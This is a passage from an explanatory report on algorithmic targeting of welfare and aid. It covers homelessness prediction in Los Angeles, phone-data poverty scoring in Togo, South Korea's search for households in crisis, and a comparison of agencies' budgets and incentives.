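The trial will also test whether the help changes what happens to people, which the model can't predict. In Santa Clara County, where people apply for aid and a questionnaire assesses their risk, 0.9% of those who got help became homeless, compared with 4.1% of similar people who didn't, according to CalMatters. That is a drop of 3.2 percentage points among people at fairly low risk, while the drop in the Los Angeles pilot was 4.3 points among people at about seven times the risk. The two studies measure homelessness differently, but the comparison suggests that the people most likely to lose their homes may also be the hardest to help with a few months of support.

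### More places, or a different order

Triage means ranking people by who should be served first when there isn't enough for everyone. A triage model expands a service only if places are added along with it. Otherwise, a better model only changes who gets the existing places.

The Los Angeles programme seems to have both rationed help and expanded it. In 2019 the list contained 10,672 people, and only 42 of them were also among the 2,522 people in the county's other prevention programmes, which mostly serve people who know they are at risk and ask for help. The overlap is small partly because the model is designed to leave out people who have recently used homeless services, but it still means that few people on the list were getting help elsewhere.

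Whether the county helps more people in total depends on its budget. Los Angeles County's *Draft FY 2026-27 Measure A Spending Plan*, which covers money from a local sales tax, kept $6.3 million for the unit, enough to support 750 clients. It proposed ending the county's funding for a prevention programme that people apply to, which served an estimated 1,100 households a year. Separate funds paid for the two programmes, and the county noted that a regional housing agency provides $114.8 million for people at risk of homelessness. If that money doesn't replace the lost places, the county will help fewer people who apply and about the same number whom the model identifies.

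### When better prediction is worth less than more capacity

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, worked out when an agency should improve its model and when it should serve more people. They measure success by the share of the worst-off people that the agency finds, and define a "prediction-access ratio":

prediction-access ratio = gain from a small increase in capacity ÷ gain from an equally small improvement in prediction

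Capacity is the share of the population that staff can check. Prediction quality is measured by R², the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the model explains. A ratio of 2 means adding a point of capacity identifies twice as many additional worst-off people as adding a point of R². At that ratio, the agency should add capacity if a point of it costs less than twice as much as a point of R².

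Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of the population, can check 20% of people and has a model with an R² of 25%. If outcomes and errors follow bell curves, it will find about 44% of that group. Raising R² to 45% brings this to about 54%, while raising capacity to 40% brings it to about 69%. The 20-point increase in capacity gains about 2.4 times as much as the same increase in R².

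Small improvements in prediction help most when a model explains almost nothing, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and the agency can check exactly as many people as it is looking for. Between those extremes, being able to check more people usually does more good. The advantage becomes very large when an agency can check only a small fraction of the people in need.

The researchers tested this on German records of 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. Their model predicted how long each person would be out of work, with an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Checking the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment found 28% of these cases, and checking 25% found 56%. To find at least three-quarters, the employment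 service would have to check about 40% of all jobseekers.

A much simpler model, a decision tree with four levels of questions that fits on one sheet of paper, found only 1–8% fewer of the worst-off people. An agency could use the tree, which caseworkers can read and explain, and make up the difference by checking a few more people.

Los Angeles is in the range where capacity should matter most, since it serves about 700 people when 7,000 are likely to become homeless. Adding 1,000 places would reach about 240 more of them. Reaching the same total with the existing 700 places would require raising the share of participants who would otherwise become homeless from 24% to 58%.

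But 1,000 more places would cost about $12 million a year, nearly twice the unit's allocation in the spending plan. The German study also assumes that a false alarm does no harm. That is reasonable if a flag leads to a meeting with a job adviser, but in Los Angeles a false alarm uses up a $12,300 place, so better prediction is worth more there than the ratio alone suggests.

The county has also found a cheaper way to improve the program, by reaching more of the people already on the list. Case managers had struggled to keep up with calling every three days, so the county hired dedicated outreach staff and cut calls to about one a week. Outreach staff think less frequent calls also seem less like a scam. The share of people who enrolled, among those the county tried to reach, rose from 21% in the pilot to 35% during the trial.

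### Scarcity and unequal groups

Ranking people by risk can also widen the relative gap between groups when money is short, as Moon and Guha (2026) show with a theoretical model in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people in need. The highest-risk category contains 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and the next contains 510 from A and 390 from B. With 1,000 places, the agency can serve everyone in both categories, which is 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so people in A are 1.5 times as likely to get help. With 100 places, it serves only the highest-risk category, which is 9% of A and 1% of B. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8, but people in A are now nine times as likely to get help.

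Los Angeles avoids part of this problem because it chooses at random from its list. Everyone on the list has the same chance of a call, so a budget cut would reduce every group's chances in the same proportion. Calling the people with the highest scores first would probably reach more people who are about to lose their homes, but it would bring back the effect Moon and Guha describe.

The lab checked whether the model overlooks some groups more than others. The model missed 56% of the Black people who became homeless, 63% of the white people and 65% of the Hispanic people. The lab did not adjust the model to select fewer Black people, because discrimination has long put them at greater risk of homelessness.

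Outreach then changed the racial and gender mix much more than the model did. In the pilot, 43% of the people who enrolled were Black, compared with 29% of those who didn't, and 65% were women, compared with 46%. Latino people made up 35% of those who enrolled and 47% of those who didn't. Testing only the model for fairness would not reveal these differences.

### Objections to scoring people at risk

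For *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 staff in Toronto's system and observed 21 at work. They argue that information about homeless clients goes out of date quickly, which limits its use in predictive models. Many clients also mistrust the services and don't want to answer long, intrusive questions. The researchers favour repeated, broader assessments by staff over a single risk score.

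The Los Angeles model replaces the questionnaire with people's medical, mental health and arrest records, which it uses before anyone has spoken to them. The main privacy protection is that the lab never sees their names, though the county has to identify people to call them. County records also take time to reach the lab, so many people on the list are already homeless when staff check it and no longer qualify for the help.

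The trial also raises a question of consent, because the people who get no offer never learn that the county is tracking what happens to them. The lab defends the random draw by saying that the unit can't serve everyone on the list anyway. That justifies leaving some people out, but not studying them without telling them.

The other main objection is that prevention can divert money from people who are already homeless. Jim Sullivan, whose team at the University of Notre Dame evaluated the Santa Clara programme, told CalMatters that giving money to people who would have coped on their own leaves less for shelters and permanent housing. So far the Los Angeles unit is too small to divert much. The draft plan set aside $6.3 million for the unit, compared with $277.5 million for temporary housing and $238.7 million for permanent housing.

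A more serious worry is that scoring lets officials manage a housing shortage without ending it. A case manager can pay off a household's overdue rent but can't lower next year's rent. In February 2026 the county supervisors approved funding for another 750 households, according to Los Angeles County's *LA County Aims to Keep People Sheltered and Housed* (2026). According to the draft plan, the evaluation's results would inform what happens to the unit next.

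## Togo: choosing aid recipients from phone data

When Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, wanted to send cash to its rural poor in 2020, it had no list of them, so it chose recipients using a machine-learning model that scored people based on how they used their mobile phones. In the areas it covered, the model found more of the poorest people than the other methods available to the government, but it still missed about half of them.

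### No register and little time

Togo closed its borders on 20 March 2020 and locked down four cities, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (2021). On 8 April the government launched Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language), a cash programme run entirely by phone.

Many countries pick aid recipients from a social registry, a database of households' living conditions. Togo had none and could not build one during a pandemic. Its last census, in 2011, did not collect data on income or possessions.

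The government had a voter register from late 2019 that listed people's home areas and occupations. It used a fixed rule to pay people in and around Lomé, the capital, whose listed occupation was informal, such as hairdresser or taxi driver. Women got about $22.50 a month and men about $20. Roughly 510,000 people received payments.

The rule suited a lockdown because it reached people who had had to stop working, but it did a bad job of identifying poor people in rural areas. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues calculated in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Nature, 2022) that the rule would have missed 78% of the poorest people in Togo's poorest areas, compared with 70% for a lottery.

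### From satellite images to a payment

For the rural phase, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and with Aiken and colleagues, who developed a new method.

The researchers began with existing estimates of the wealth of every 2.4 km square in Togo. These came from a model trained to predict wealth from satellite images, using household surveys in neighbouring countries. The researchers averaged the estimates for each of the 397 cantons, Togo's smallest districts, and the government limited the programme to the poorest 100.

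In September 2020 Togo's statistics institute phoned people who seemed to live in those cantons and completed 8,915 usable interviews. A full consumption survey covers more than 200 items and takes about three hours, which is too long for a phone call. Interviewers asked about possessions and family members instead, and the researchers estimated each person's daily consumption from 12 of these facts. This method, called a proxy means test, is a common way to judge poverty where officials can't see incomes.

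Togo's two mobile operators then supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile money payments. The researchers replaced the phone numbers with codes, turned the records into about 1,000 measures for each subscriber, and trained a model to predict low consumption as measured in the survey. The locations of people's calls were the most useful for prediction, but night calls, mobile data use and mobile money payments also helped.

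The model could then score people whom nobody had interviewed. Those it estimated were living on less than $1.25 a day, about 29% of subscribers in the chosen areas, qualified. The programme sent many of them text messages encouraging them to register. Applicants dialled a free number on any basic phone, entered their voter ID and answered a few questions. Successful applicants received monthly mobile money payments of about $15.50 for women and $13 for men. Between November 2020 and August 2021 the rural programme paid 138,589 people.

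### How many of the poorest it found

The programme had money for 29% of the people who registered, so Aiken and colleagues calculated how many of the poorest 29% each method would pick if it could pick only 29% of people. They tested the methods on the phone survey of the poorest cantons, then simulated a national programme using a 2018–19 field survey that had measured consumption in full.

| Method | Poorest people missed, rural programme | Poorest people missed, imaginary national programme |
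|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Proxy means test, using a full household register | not tested | 37% |

Of every 1,000 phone users in the poorest cantons, the model would have selected about 136 of the 290 poorest, compared with 113 if aid had been allocated by prefecture and 87 by lottery. The government had been considering choosing by area, so the model improved on the likely alternative. In the national test, the model did barely better than choosing by canton and slightly worse than a rule that put farm workers first.

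The second comparison is with a register of every household's possessions and family circumstances, which Togo did not have. Officials using such a register would have missed between 37% and 46% of the poorest, depending on the formula. The phone model missed 50%, which meant 9–35% more wrongful exclusions. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers built and tested their means test on the same survey, whereas a real register goes out of date.

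These figures come from the people who built the model, and the rural test relied on a rough measure of poverty. The researchers had no direct data on consumption there, so they counted people as poor if the proxy means test classified them that way. That test explained 48% of the variation in consumption across the country, but a version made for rural areas explained only 17%. The model's mistakes also mattered less than the percentages suggest. About 76% of the people in the phone survey lived on less than $1.90 a day, so many of those who wrongly got money were poor too.

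Machine learning helped here, since the simple rule based on phone spending barely beat a lottery. The advantage of machine learning seems to come from using a new kind of data. In the nine African countries covered by *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025), a machine-learning method predicted poverty about as well as ordinary regression.

### People the model never scored

In 2018–19 only half of rural adults owned a phone (71% of men and 33% of women). Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could test this only for households with phone records. A woman who had no phone and could not borrow one could not apply.

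The program also missed people at other stages. About 13% of adults had no voter ID, according to the electoral commission. About 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no calls or texts in the previous months, so the model had no data to score. About 40% of voters in the chosen cantons tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts.

The last two figures mean that about 29% of voters there registered. The model picked about 61% of the poorest people who registered. If the poorest registered at the same rate as everyone else, about 18% of them got the money, and a perfect model would have raised that only to 29%. Most of the exclusion therefore happened at registration, as it did with the food aid letters in Pennsylvania.

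The method also raises a privacy problem. Survey respondents agreed to let the researchers link their answers to their phone records, but the model estimated the consumption of several million subscribers across the whole network, most of whom never applied for aid. Aiken and colleagues warn that outsiders can often identify some of the people in such records, even without names or phone numbers.

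### What the money did

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the rural payments. Of 49,083 people who had registered and qualified, 27,673 got their money immediately. The other 21,410 got it from June 2021 and did not know it was coming. In May 2021, before the second group was paid, interviewers surveyed 9,511 people from both groups.

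People who received the payments had better food security (by 0.06 standard deviations) and mental health (0.07), and rated their own economic standing slightly higher (0.04). These gains are small. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 52% of it. But the payments were also small, totalling about $65–78, and the effects are similar to those of other pandemic cash programmes.

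The researchers then tried to detect the same gains from phone records alone, and failed. The records could roughly separate poorer people from better-off ones, but they could not show whether someone had eaten better that month. This weakens one hope raised in the Nature study, that phone data might identify the people whose living standards had fallen most in a crisis.

### Phone data against surveys and neighbours

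*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test in southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly was paying about $300 each to 22,000 households. The team measured the full consumption of 5,006 households and checked what share of the poorest 21% each method identified. A proxy means test identified 52%, phone data 32%, and meetings at which neighbours ranked one another 26%. A lottery would have identified 21%.

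The neighbours may have chosen recipients better than their result suggests. They were more likely to choose widows and widowers, and may have been considering hardships that a measure of spending leaves out.

More accurate selection also costs more. Interviewing a household for the means test cost about $1.25 in Bangladesh and typically costs about $4 elsewhere, while scoring one more phone user costs almost nothing. Money spent on interviews leaves less for recipients. The researchers calculated how much of the benefit of perfect selection each method would deliver, allowing for these costs and for money mattering more to poorer people.

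| Method | Bangladesh | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Phone data | 45.1% | 68.1% |
| Neighbours' ranking | 38.8% | not tested |

Phone data did slightly better than surveys in Togo, but the figures leave out households without phones, which favours the phone method. However, the calculation uses survey costs equivalent to $1.25 per household, while the researchers put Togo's actual cost at $4. Using the higher figure would widen the phone method's lead. At $4 per interview, phone data did better in Togo when the programme's budget was below $51 for each household it had to screen. In Bangladesh the threshold was $15. Phone data are therefore most useful to governments that have to spread a little money across a large population.

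Similarly, phone data were nearly as good as a survey of possessions at identifying ultra-poor households in Afghanistan, according to *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field.

Richer governments may have better records to work with. In September 2026 the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur presented a "Family Score", developed with the state of Andhra Pradesh, that judges households' circumstances from data the government already holds. According to Rediff's *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery* (2026), the institute said its models can outperform conventional surveys at little extra cost. The institute does not seem to have published an error rate, and its claim is hard to judge without knowing which surveys it was referring to and how it determined who was poor. In Bangladesh the survey-based test was far more accurate than the phone model.

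### How quickly the models go stale

Targeting by phone data gets less accurate over time as people's phones, habits and finances change. In the Nature study, targeting with a model and phone records about 18 months out of date identified 10–14% fewer of the right people. That would cut the rural model's success rate from 47% to roughly 41%, barely above the 39% from paying everyone in the poorest prefectures. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network a year earlier.

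Proxy means tests also become less accurate over time, and they are particularly weak in a crisis. Researchers explain on the World Bank's data blog that a family's housing, possessions and education barely change when its income collapses, so a model that relies on them doesn't detect the rise in poverty. A more sophisticated algorithm doesn't help, because the data don't reflect the lost income.

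### What Togo uses now

Togo has since gone back to more traditional methods for its main cash programme. In December 2025 it began paying 25,000 CFA francs each to poor households selected by a proxy means test, according to Togo First's *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households* (2025). Togo First's *After Lomé Launch, Togo Expands Cash Transfers Nationwide* (2025) adds that officials chose recipients from census data and checked them in more than 1,700 villages. The payments still go out by mobile money. The budget of 3.5 billion francs covers 140,000 payments, so the 700,000 in the first article's headline must be people rather than households, at about five per household.

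Novissi paid another 142,000 people in 2024–25, and the government still promotes it abroad. Icilome's *Togo / Le programme Novissi vanté en Corée du Sud* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, criticises the digital minister for presenting the programme at an AI summit in Seoul although the national audit court had found irregularities in the 2020 Covid fund. The irregularities listed in the article concern how officials transferred and accounted for money, not how the programme chose recipients.

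A household register and a national ID number are meant to improve the selection of aid recipients, but officials were still enrolling people for the ID in parts of the country in May 2026, according to Togo First's *Togo expands biometric identification drive to Plateaux Region* (2026).

In 2020 the rural programme had about $4 million for 154,238 registrants, or $26 each if it had paid everyone. Aiken and colleagues calculated that concentrating the money on poorer people would do more good than giving everyone a share, and the model helped with that. But, as in Los Angeles, adding places could do more than improving prediction. With twice the money, even a lottery would have reached 58% of the poorest registrants, compared with the 47% of the poorest that the model found in the researchers' test.

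Donors and ministers decide how many people can receive aid. The World Bank's *Togo's New Flagship Social Safety Net Program Receives $100 Million* (2023) announced funding to extend cash payments to all the extremely poor households that Togo identifies. The programme's budget will rise almost ninefold in 2027, to 31.56 billion CFA francs, according to allAfrica's *Togo* (2026). The number of people it pays directly should double from 80,000 to 160,000 that year and reach 240,000 in 2028.

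## South Korea: searching for households that have not asked for help

Togo had no register of households, so it estimated who was poor from phone records. South Korea has far richer records, and since 2015 it has used them to look for people in trouble who have not applied for help. A machine-learned risk score flags people based on signs such as unpaid bills, missed insurance contributions and debts, and local officials phone or visit them. The system flags more than a million people a year. About half of those flagged in 2023 got some help, mostly from charities, and fewer than 2% got the country's main benefit for poor people.

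### The deaths behind the search

In February 2014 a mother and her two daughters took their own lives in Songpa, a district of Seoul. Hyon Joo Lee's *Application-Requirementism* (2026), a brief from the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, lists illness, medical costs, debt and lost income among the causes. Strict benefit rules also played a part, including one that took account of relatives' duty to support the family.

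Under South Korean law, people generally have to apply for a benefit to get it. After the Songpa deaths, parliament passed an act that gave officials a legal basis to search for people who might qualify, and the search system began in December 2015.

*국내 사회보장 영역에서 인공지능 기술 적용 현황과 함의* (Kim, 2025) describes how the search has been expanded after later deaths. Its author, Kim Eun-ha, heads a research centre at the Korea Social Security Information Service, the agency that runs the search. After a mother and daughter died in Jeungpyeong in 2018, the government widened the range of people it looked for. After a mother and son who had fled North Korea died in 2019, it required local governments to carry out their own surveys. In 2022 another mother and two daughters died, in Suwon. Debt collectors were pursuing them, and they had not registered where they lived. The government responded by collecting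 more data and using mobile phone numbers to trace people.

### A round of the search

The system drew on 16 types of information in 2015 and now uses 47, from 21 institutions. The information includes electricity and water cut-offs, overdue health insurance premiums, heavy medical spending and signs of job loss. Local governments can combine these types of information. For example, Gyeonggi Province looked for older people behind on their electricity or phone bills and for middle-aged people living alone who owed rent, according to Asia Economy's *Gyeonggi-do Identified and Supported 20,756 Crisis Citizens Last Year Using Big Data*.

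Each round starts with about 11 million records. The agency merges duplicates and removes people who have died or whose address is unknown, which leaves about 9.5 million. It then adds information about their households and runs the model. The current model combines several methods built from many decision trees, with separate versions for people who live alone and for larger households. It produces a list of about 150,000 people, or 1.6% of those it scored. Recent lists have been a little longer, with about 190,000 people in the round that began in October 2026, according to *복지부, 19만명 대상 복지사각지대 발굴…사금융 피해자 '긴급의뢰 체계' 가동* (Shin, 2026).

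Removing people without a known address makes sense, since officials couldn't visit them. But it risks missing people who are hiding from creditors, as the Suwon family seems to have been.

Welfare teams in neighbourhood offices get the names for their area. They phone or visit, work out what is wrong, tell people which benefits they could claim and help them apply. The flag itself doesn't entitle anyone to anything. Staff then record what help each person got, and the agency uses these results to refine the model.

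If a destitute man owns a car that puts him over the eligibility limit, or refuses to open the door, staff will record that he got no help. A model trained on these records may learn to rank people like him lower, even though they need help.

In a 2024 health and welfare ministry pilot, some offices used an automated phone system to make the first call to people on the list and ask about their situation and needs. Gwanak, a district of Seoul, joined because it had too few staff for in-depth counselling, according to Asia Economy's *Gwanak-gu Introduces Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Identify Welfare Blind Spots*. The calls could free staff to visit the people in most trouble, but they could also miss people who hang up on a recorded voice. The district does not seem to have published figures on either.

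### From a million names to 23,000 benefits

The main benefit is National Basic Livelihood Security, which pays living costs and helps with medical care, housing and education. It had 2,836,706 recipients in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Adults aged 65 and older make up 44% of basic livelihood security* (2026). Kim reproduces the ministry's figures for the search up to 2023, and Park's *Number of People Identified and Supported in Welfare Blind Spots Increases 44-Fold* (2026) gives those for 2025.

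| Year | People flagged | Got any help | Got the basic benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 115,000 | 18,000 (16.0%) | 2,000 (1.7%) |
| 2016 | 209,000 | 47,000 (22.4%) | 3,100 (1.5%) |
| 2017 | 299,000 | 77,000 (25.7%) | 6,700 (2.2%) |
| 2018 | 367,000 | 133,000 (36.4%) | 18,300 (5.0%) |
| 2019 | 633,000 | 228,000 (36.0%) | 17,700 (2.8%) |
| 2020 | 1,098,000 | 443,000 (40.3%) | 23,700 (2.2%) |
| 2021 | 1,340,000 | 664,000 (49.5%) | 28,600 (2.1%) |
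| 2022 | 1,208,000 | 606,000 (50.2%) | 25,700 (2.1%) |
| 2023 | 1,389,000 | 686,000 (49.4%) | 23,000 (1.7%) |
| 2025 | 1,370,000 | 880,000 (63.9%) | no separate figure |

Between 2018 and 2023 the number of people flagged nearly quadrupled, but the number who got the basic benefit rose by a quarter. The ministry does not publish how many people its staff spoke to. A person flagged in several rounds may also be counted more than once.

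Of every 1,000 people flagged in 2023, 494 got some help, a figure that counts a food parcel the same as a monthly income. For 399, the help came from private sources, such as food banks, the Red Cross or charitable donations. Another 60 got other public services, such as a discount on their bills or help from a carer, and 13 got emergency aid. Only 17 got the basic benefit, and 5 got support for people just above the poverty line.

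Lee reports a share of 4.3% for the basic benefit between 2016 and 2021, higher than the 2.5% calculated from the ministry's table. The two sources may count people differently, but both figures are low. Seoul Shinmun's *위기신호 945만명 찾고도…긴급복지 손길은 고작 1.4%* (2026) reports that 9.45 million people have been flagged since 2015 and that 1.4% of them got emergency aid.

In 2025, 298,000 people got public help, more than twice as many as in 2023, while the number who got private help barely changed. Almost all of the recent rise in the support rate therefore came from public services, though the ministry has not said which ones. Edaily's *AI로 복지서비스 지원율 3배 높였다…한국사회보장정보원 공공혁신 수상* (2026) credits AI with tripling the rate over ten years. That probably overstates AI's role, because the rate also depends on how much help local offices have to offer. Sejong helped 94.8% of the people flagged there in 2025,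 compared with 63.9% nationally, and the model alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

### Why so few people get a benefit

The biggest obstacle is the eligibility rules. A single person qualifies for the living-cost payment only if their "countable income", which includes an amount for assets, is at or below 32% of the national median, about 820,000 won a month in 2026. Suppose a retired man has a pension of 600,000 won a month, all of which counts, and officials count his savings and car as another 300,000. He is over the limit and gets no living-cost payment, though he could still get help with rent and medical bills.

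Some people also turn help down. In *복지사 1명이 100명 발굴… 접촉 응해도 10명 중 3명 ‘재고립’*, Lee Ji-min (2026) reported from a welfare centre in Songpa, the district where the 2014 deaths happened. One worker there had found 100 people, and three in ten of those who accepted contact later became isolated again. The law has often prevented officials from acting when someone refuses to apply.

The third constraint is staff. South Korea has about 24,000 welfare officials in its town and neighbourhood offices, according to Asia Economy's *No Need to Apply... "Lee Jaemyung-Style Proactive Welfare" Takes Care of You*. The 1.37 million people flagged in 2025 come to about 57 per official, on top of their normal work, and many officials do other jobs. Kim found no evidence that AI has reduced routine work in social security or improved the service. Research with frontline staff suggests that they mostly experience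 a new system as extra work, because someone has to follow up every name.

The ministry gives local governments a reason to look for people in need. It assesses all 227 of them on how they run the system, and Asia Economy's *Boseong County Selected as Excellent Institution for Welfare Blind Spot Discovery* reports that two won recognition in 2025 for finding such people. The US payment error rate carries no equivalent reward. But if any help counts toward the assessment, an office can score well by handing out food parcels.

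### Does the model find the right people?

People outside the agency can't tell from the published figures how well the system finds households that need help. Half of the people flagged in 2023 got no help, but some of them were coping, some were poor and did not meet the eligibility rules, and others refused help or had moved. The figures also leave out people in serious trouble whom the model ranked too low to be flagged. Kim acknowledges that the system has repeatedly missed high-risk households, and that these failures usually come to light when someone dies.

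Officials could test the model by also calling a few thousand people chosen at random from the 9.5 million and comparing the share who needed help with the share among people on the model's list. Britain's benefits department does something similar with its model for advance payments.

The state auditor has tested another Korean system, which recommends jobs to people looking for work. Kim reports that jobseekers applied for 9.45% of the vacancies recommended by the first AI version, against 15.22% for the older system it was meant to improve on. A later version reached 12.99%, but the older system had risen to 18.36%. The search for poor households uses different data and methods, so these results don't show how well it works, but they are a good reason to test it in the same way.

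Kim reports privacy complaints during visits. People ask how the official knew they were in trouble, and some are upset. Even if a visit does no financial harm, it shows people that the state has been checking their unpaid bills. The government can point to the act passed after the Songpa deaths as its legal basis. According to Park Dong-hyun's *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입* (2026), the government also plans ethics standards and impact assessments for public-sector AI. Kim thinks a legal basis isn't enough, and that staff must explain themselves and win people over.

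The objection will probably get stronger. Until now, an unpaid utility bill has generally counted as a warning sign only once a household was three months behind. Under a May 2026 plan, the government wants to react to sudden changes in electricity or water use before any bill is overdue, which would require it to monitor households that pay on time.

### Paying people who have not applied

In August 2025 President Lee Jae-myung called the need to apply for benefits a "very cruel system" that leaves some people to die. He suggested paying everyone and having those who didn't need the money return it. The deaths of a family in Ulju added to the pressure for change, and in May 2026 his government announced a plan to pay some benefits automatically. Under the Dutch outreach bill, people would still have to apply.

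| Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Running | Disability child allowance, paid automatically since April 2025 to children already on certain basic benefits; regular notices telling people who have signed up what they may qualify for |
| Law, starting in early 2027 | Automatic child allowance, parental benefit and birth voucher; a basis for moving people onto the basic and disability pensions automatically |
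| Announced | Officials applying without consent for some families in crisis; earlier warning signs; more welfare staff; a single AI service for benefits and other public services in 2027 |

Some families had missed the disability child allowance, worth up to 220,000 won a month, only because they hadn't applied, according to Asia Economy's *Disability Child Allowance Now Paid Automatically*. Regular Welfare Membership notices began in the first half of 2026 and use people's latest income and asset records, according to Edaily's *몰라서 못 받는 복지 없게"…복지멤버십 정기안내 첫 시행* (2026).

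According to Shin (2026), in *아동수당·부모급여·첫만남이용권 자동 지급…공포 3개월 후 시행*, parliament passed the six acts behind the second row on 1 October 2026, and they take effect three months after promulgation. Registering a birth will be enough to start the payments. This requires a fixed rule and a reliable birth register, but no prediction.

Under the May plan, officials could also apply for benefits on behalf of a household against its wishes if it urgently needs help and includes children or people with developmental disabilities. If the household received too much, the official would not have to recover the money. This would give officials less reason to hold back for fear of being blamed for an overpayment.

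None of this makes the living-cost payment automatic for poor households in general, the main group the search looks for. The health and welfare minister has said that automatic payment will start with universal benefits, because means-tested ones would need up-to-date figures on income and assets. Lee says that official records omit some shareholdings, untaxed earnings and people's capacity to work, and that much of the other information is out of date. In 2020 the government paid Covid relief to everyone, partly because its data weren't good enough to select recipients.

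Lee also defends the application itself. It creates a record of the day someone asked for help, which makes it easier to prove that an office delayed or forgot. Without it, an eligible person whom the computer fails to identify may have no record to cite. And if the state pays first and checks later, recipients could have to repay money because of the state's mistakes, as Dutch parents did.

Critics of the president argue that the application is the wrong target. One of them, Nam, says the real cruelty is cutting welfare and limiting it to the very poorest. A survey of poor people not receiving the basic benefit gives this view some support. The most common reason for not applying, given by 19.3%, was that the rules were so strict that they expected to fail. Only 1.9% hadn't heard of the programme, and 1.3% blamed a complicated process. But some of the 19.3% may have been wrong about their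 chances, as many British pensioners were about Pension Credit. Automatic checks would find and help those people, but the rest would need looser rules.

Automatic payment also requires enough funding. In November 2026, weeks before parental benefit was due to become automatic, dozens of local governments were paying it late because births had risen faster than their budgets allowed for, according to *Child care benefits delayed across Korea as birth rate rebound drains budget* (Lee Seung-ku, 2026).

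## Why agencies lean toward exclusion, and when they do not

Agencies put more effort into stopping payments than into finding people who are missing out, and the usual explanation is money, which also delayed South Korea's parental benefit. What agencies measure, what ministers fear and what vendors sell may matter too, and the nine cases differ on all three.

| Case | Who paid for the benefit | Who stood to save | What officials measured | Who built or ran the tool | What happened |
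|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Mostly the federal government | The state, on running costs | Speed of decisions | IBM and partners | SNAP enrolment 15% lower after a year |
| Australia (Robodebt) | Federal government | Federal budget | Savings | Government department | Unlawful debts for about 433,000 people |
| Netherlands (childcare benefit) | National government | Tax authority, which had to cover its fraud costs | Money recovered | Tax authority | More than 40,000 recognised victims |
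| US food aid | Federal government; many states will pay a share from October 2027 | States that avoid the penalty | Payment errors | Vendors such as SAS | Too early to tell |
| Medicare pilot | Federal government | Medicare and the companies | Averted spending, quality of decisions | Six technology companies | Steroid injections down 15% |
| United Kingdom | Central government | The Treasury | Overpayments and savings | DWP | DWP reviewed 1.15 million claims and wrote to 2,409 households |
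| Los Angeles | County, from a fixed sum | Nobody directly | Homelessness among people offered help | University researchers | Help for about 700 households a year |
| Togo (rural phase) | Government and donors, from a fixed sum | Nobody | Share of the poorest reached | Researchers | Payments to 138,589 people |
| South Korea | Charities for most of the help, the state for the basic benefit | Nobody directly | People flagged and helped | Government agency | In 2023, half got some help and 1.7% got the basic benefit |

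### Budgets

An agency's accounts show a saving when it stops a payment and extra spending when it persuades someone to claim. On DWP's more cautious measure, each Universal Credit review saved the Treasury about £195 after costs, while each letter in the Pension Credit trial added roughly £190 a year to spending.

A public body has more financial reason to encourage claims when another body pays the benefit. The mayor of London and the Welsh Government both funded campaigns to get pensioners to claim Pension Credit, which the Treasury pays for. Pennsylvania likewise wrote to people about SNAP when the federal government paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. States' incentive to do this will weaken from October 2027, when many of them start paying part of that cost.

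Outreach is also easier to fund when the budget can't grow. Los Angeles and Togo each had a fixed sum to spend, so finding more people in need lengthened the queue without increasing spending. In South Korea, charities and other private sources supplied about four-fifths of the help that flagged people got in 2023. Prevention can also pay for itself. The OECD describes German safety inspectors who can reach only 1% of companies and use a model to choose which building sites to visit. They reached more than 4,000 sites that had never been inspected, and the project's estimated savings on compensation and rehabilitation are about €250 million over five years.

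Indiana does not fit this explanation well. The federal government paid for all SNAP benefits there, as it did in Pennsylvania, so the state gained nothing from a smaller SNAP bill. It did help to pay for Medicaid. If people had lost benefits because the state wanted to cut benefit spending, Medicaid should have lost a larger share of its recipients than SNAP, but it lost a much smaller one. Indiana wanted to spend less on running the system, and people lost benefits because the cheaper system worked badly. Who pays for a benefit therefore seems to explain an agency's willingness to do outreach better than it explains this kind of exclusion.

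### What agencies measure

Agencies publish improper payment rates every year but rarely report how often they wrongly exclude eligible people, and the SNAP penalty charges states large sums only for improper payments.

Two cases suggest that measurement matters less than critics of the penalty think. Britain publishes estimates of both unclaimed Pension Credit and overpayments, yet DWP still spends far more on finding overpayments. Publishing a number seems to change little unless someone loses money or a job over it. Corinth found no clear sign that SNAP enrolment fell further in the US states with the most to gain from cutting their error rates.

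Rewarding agencies for reaching people also has a drawback. South Korea counts a food parcel as help, so its figures can improve without anyone's income rising.

### What a tax audit looks for

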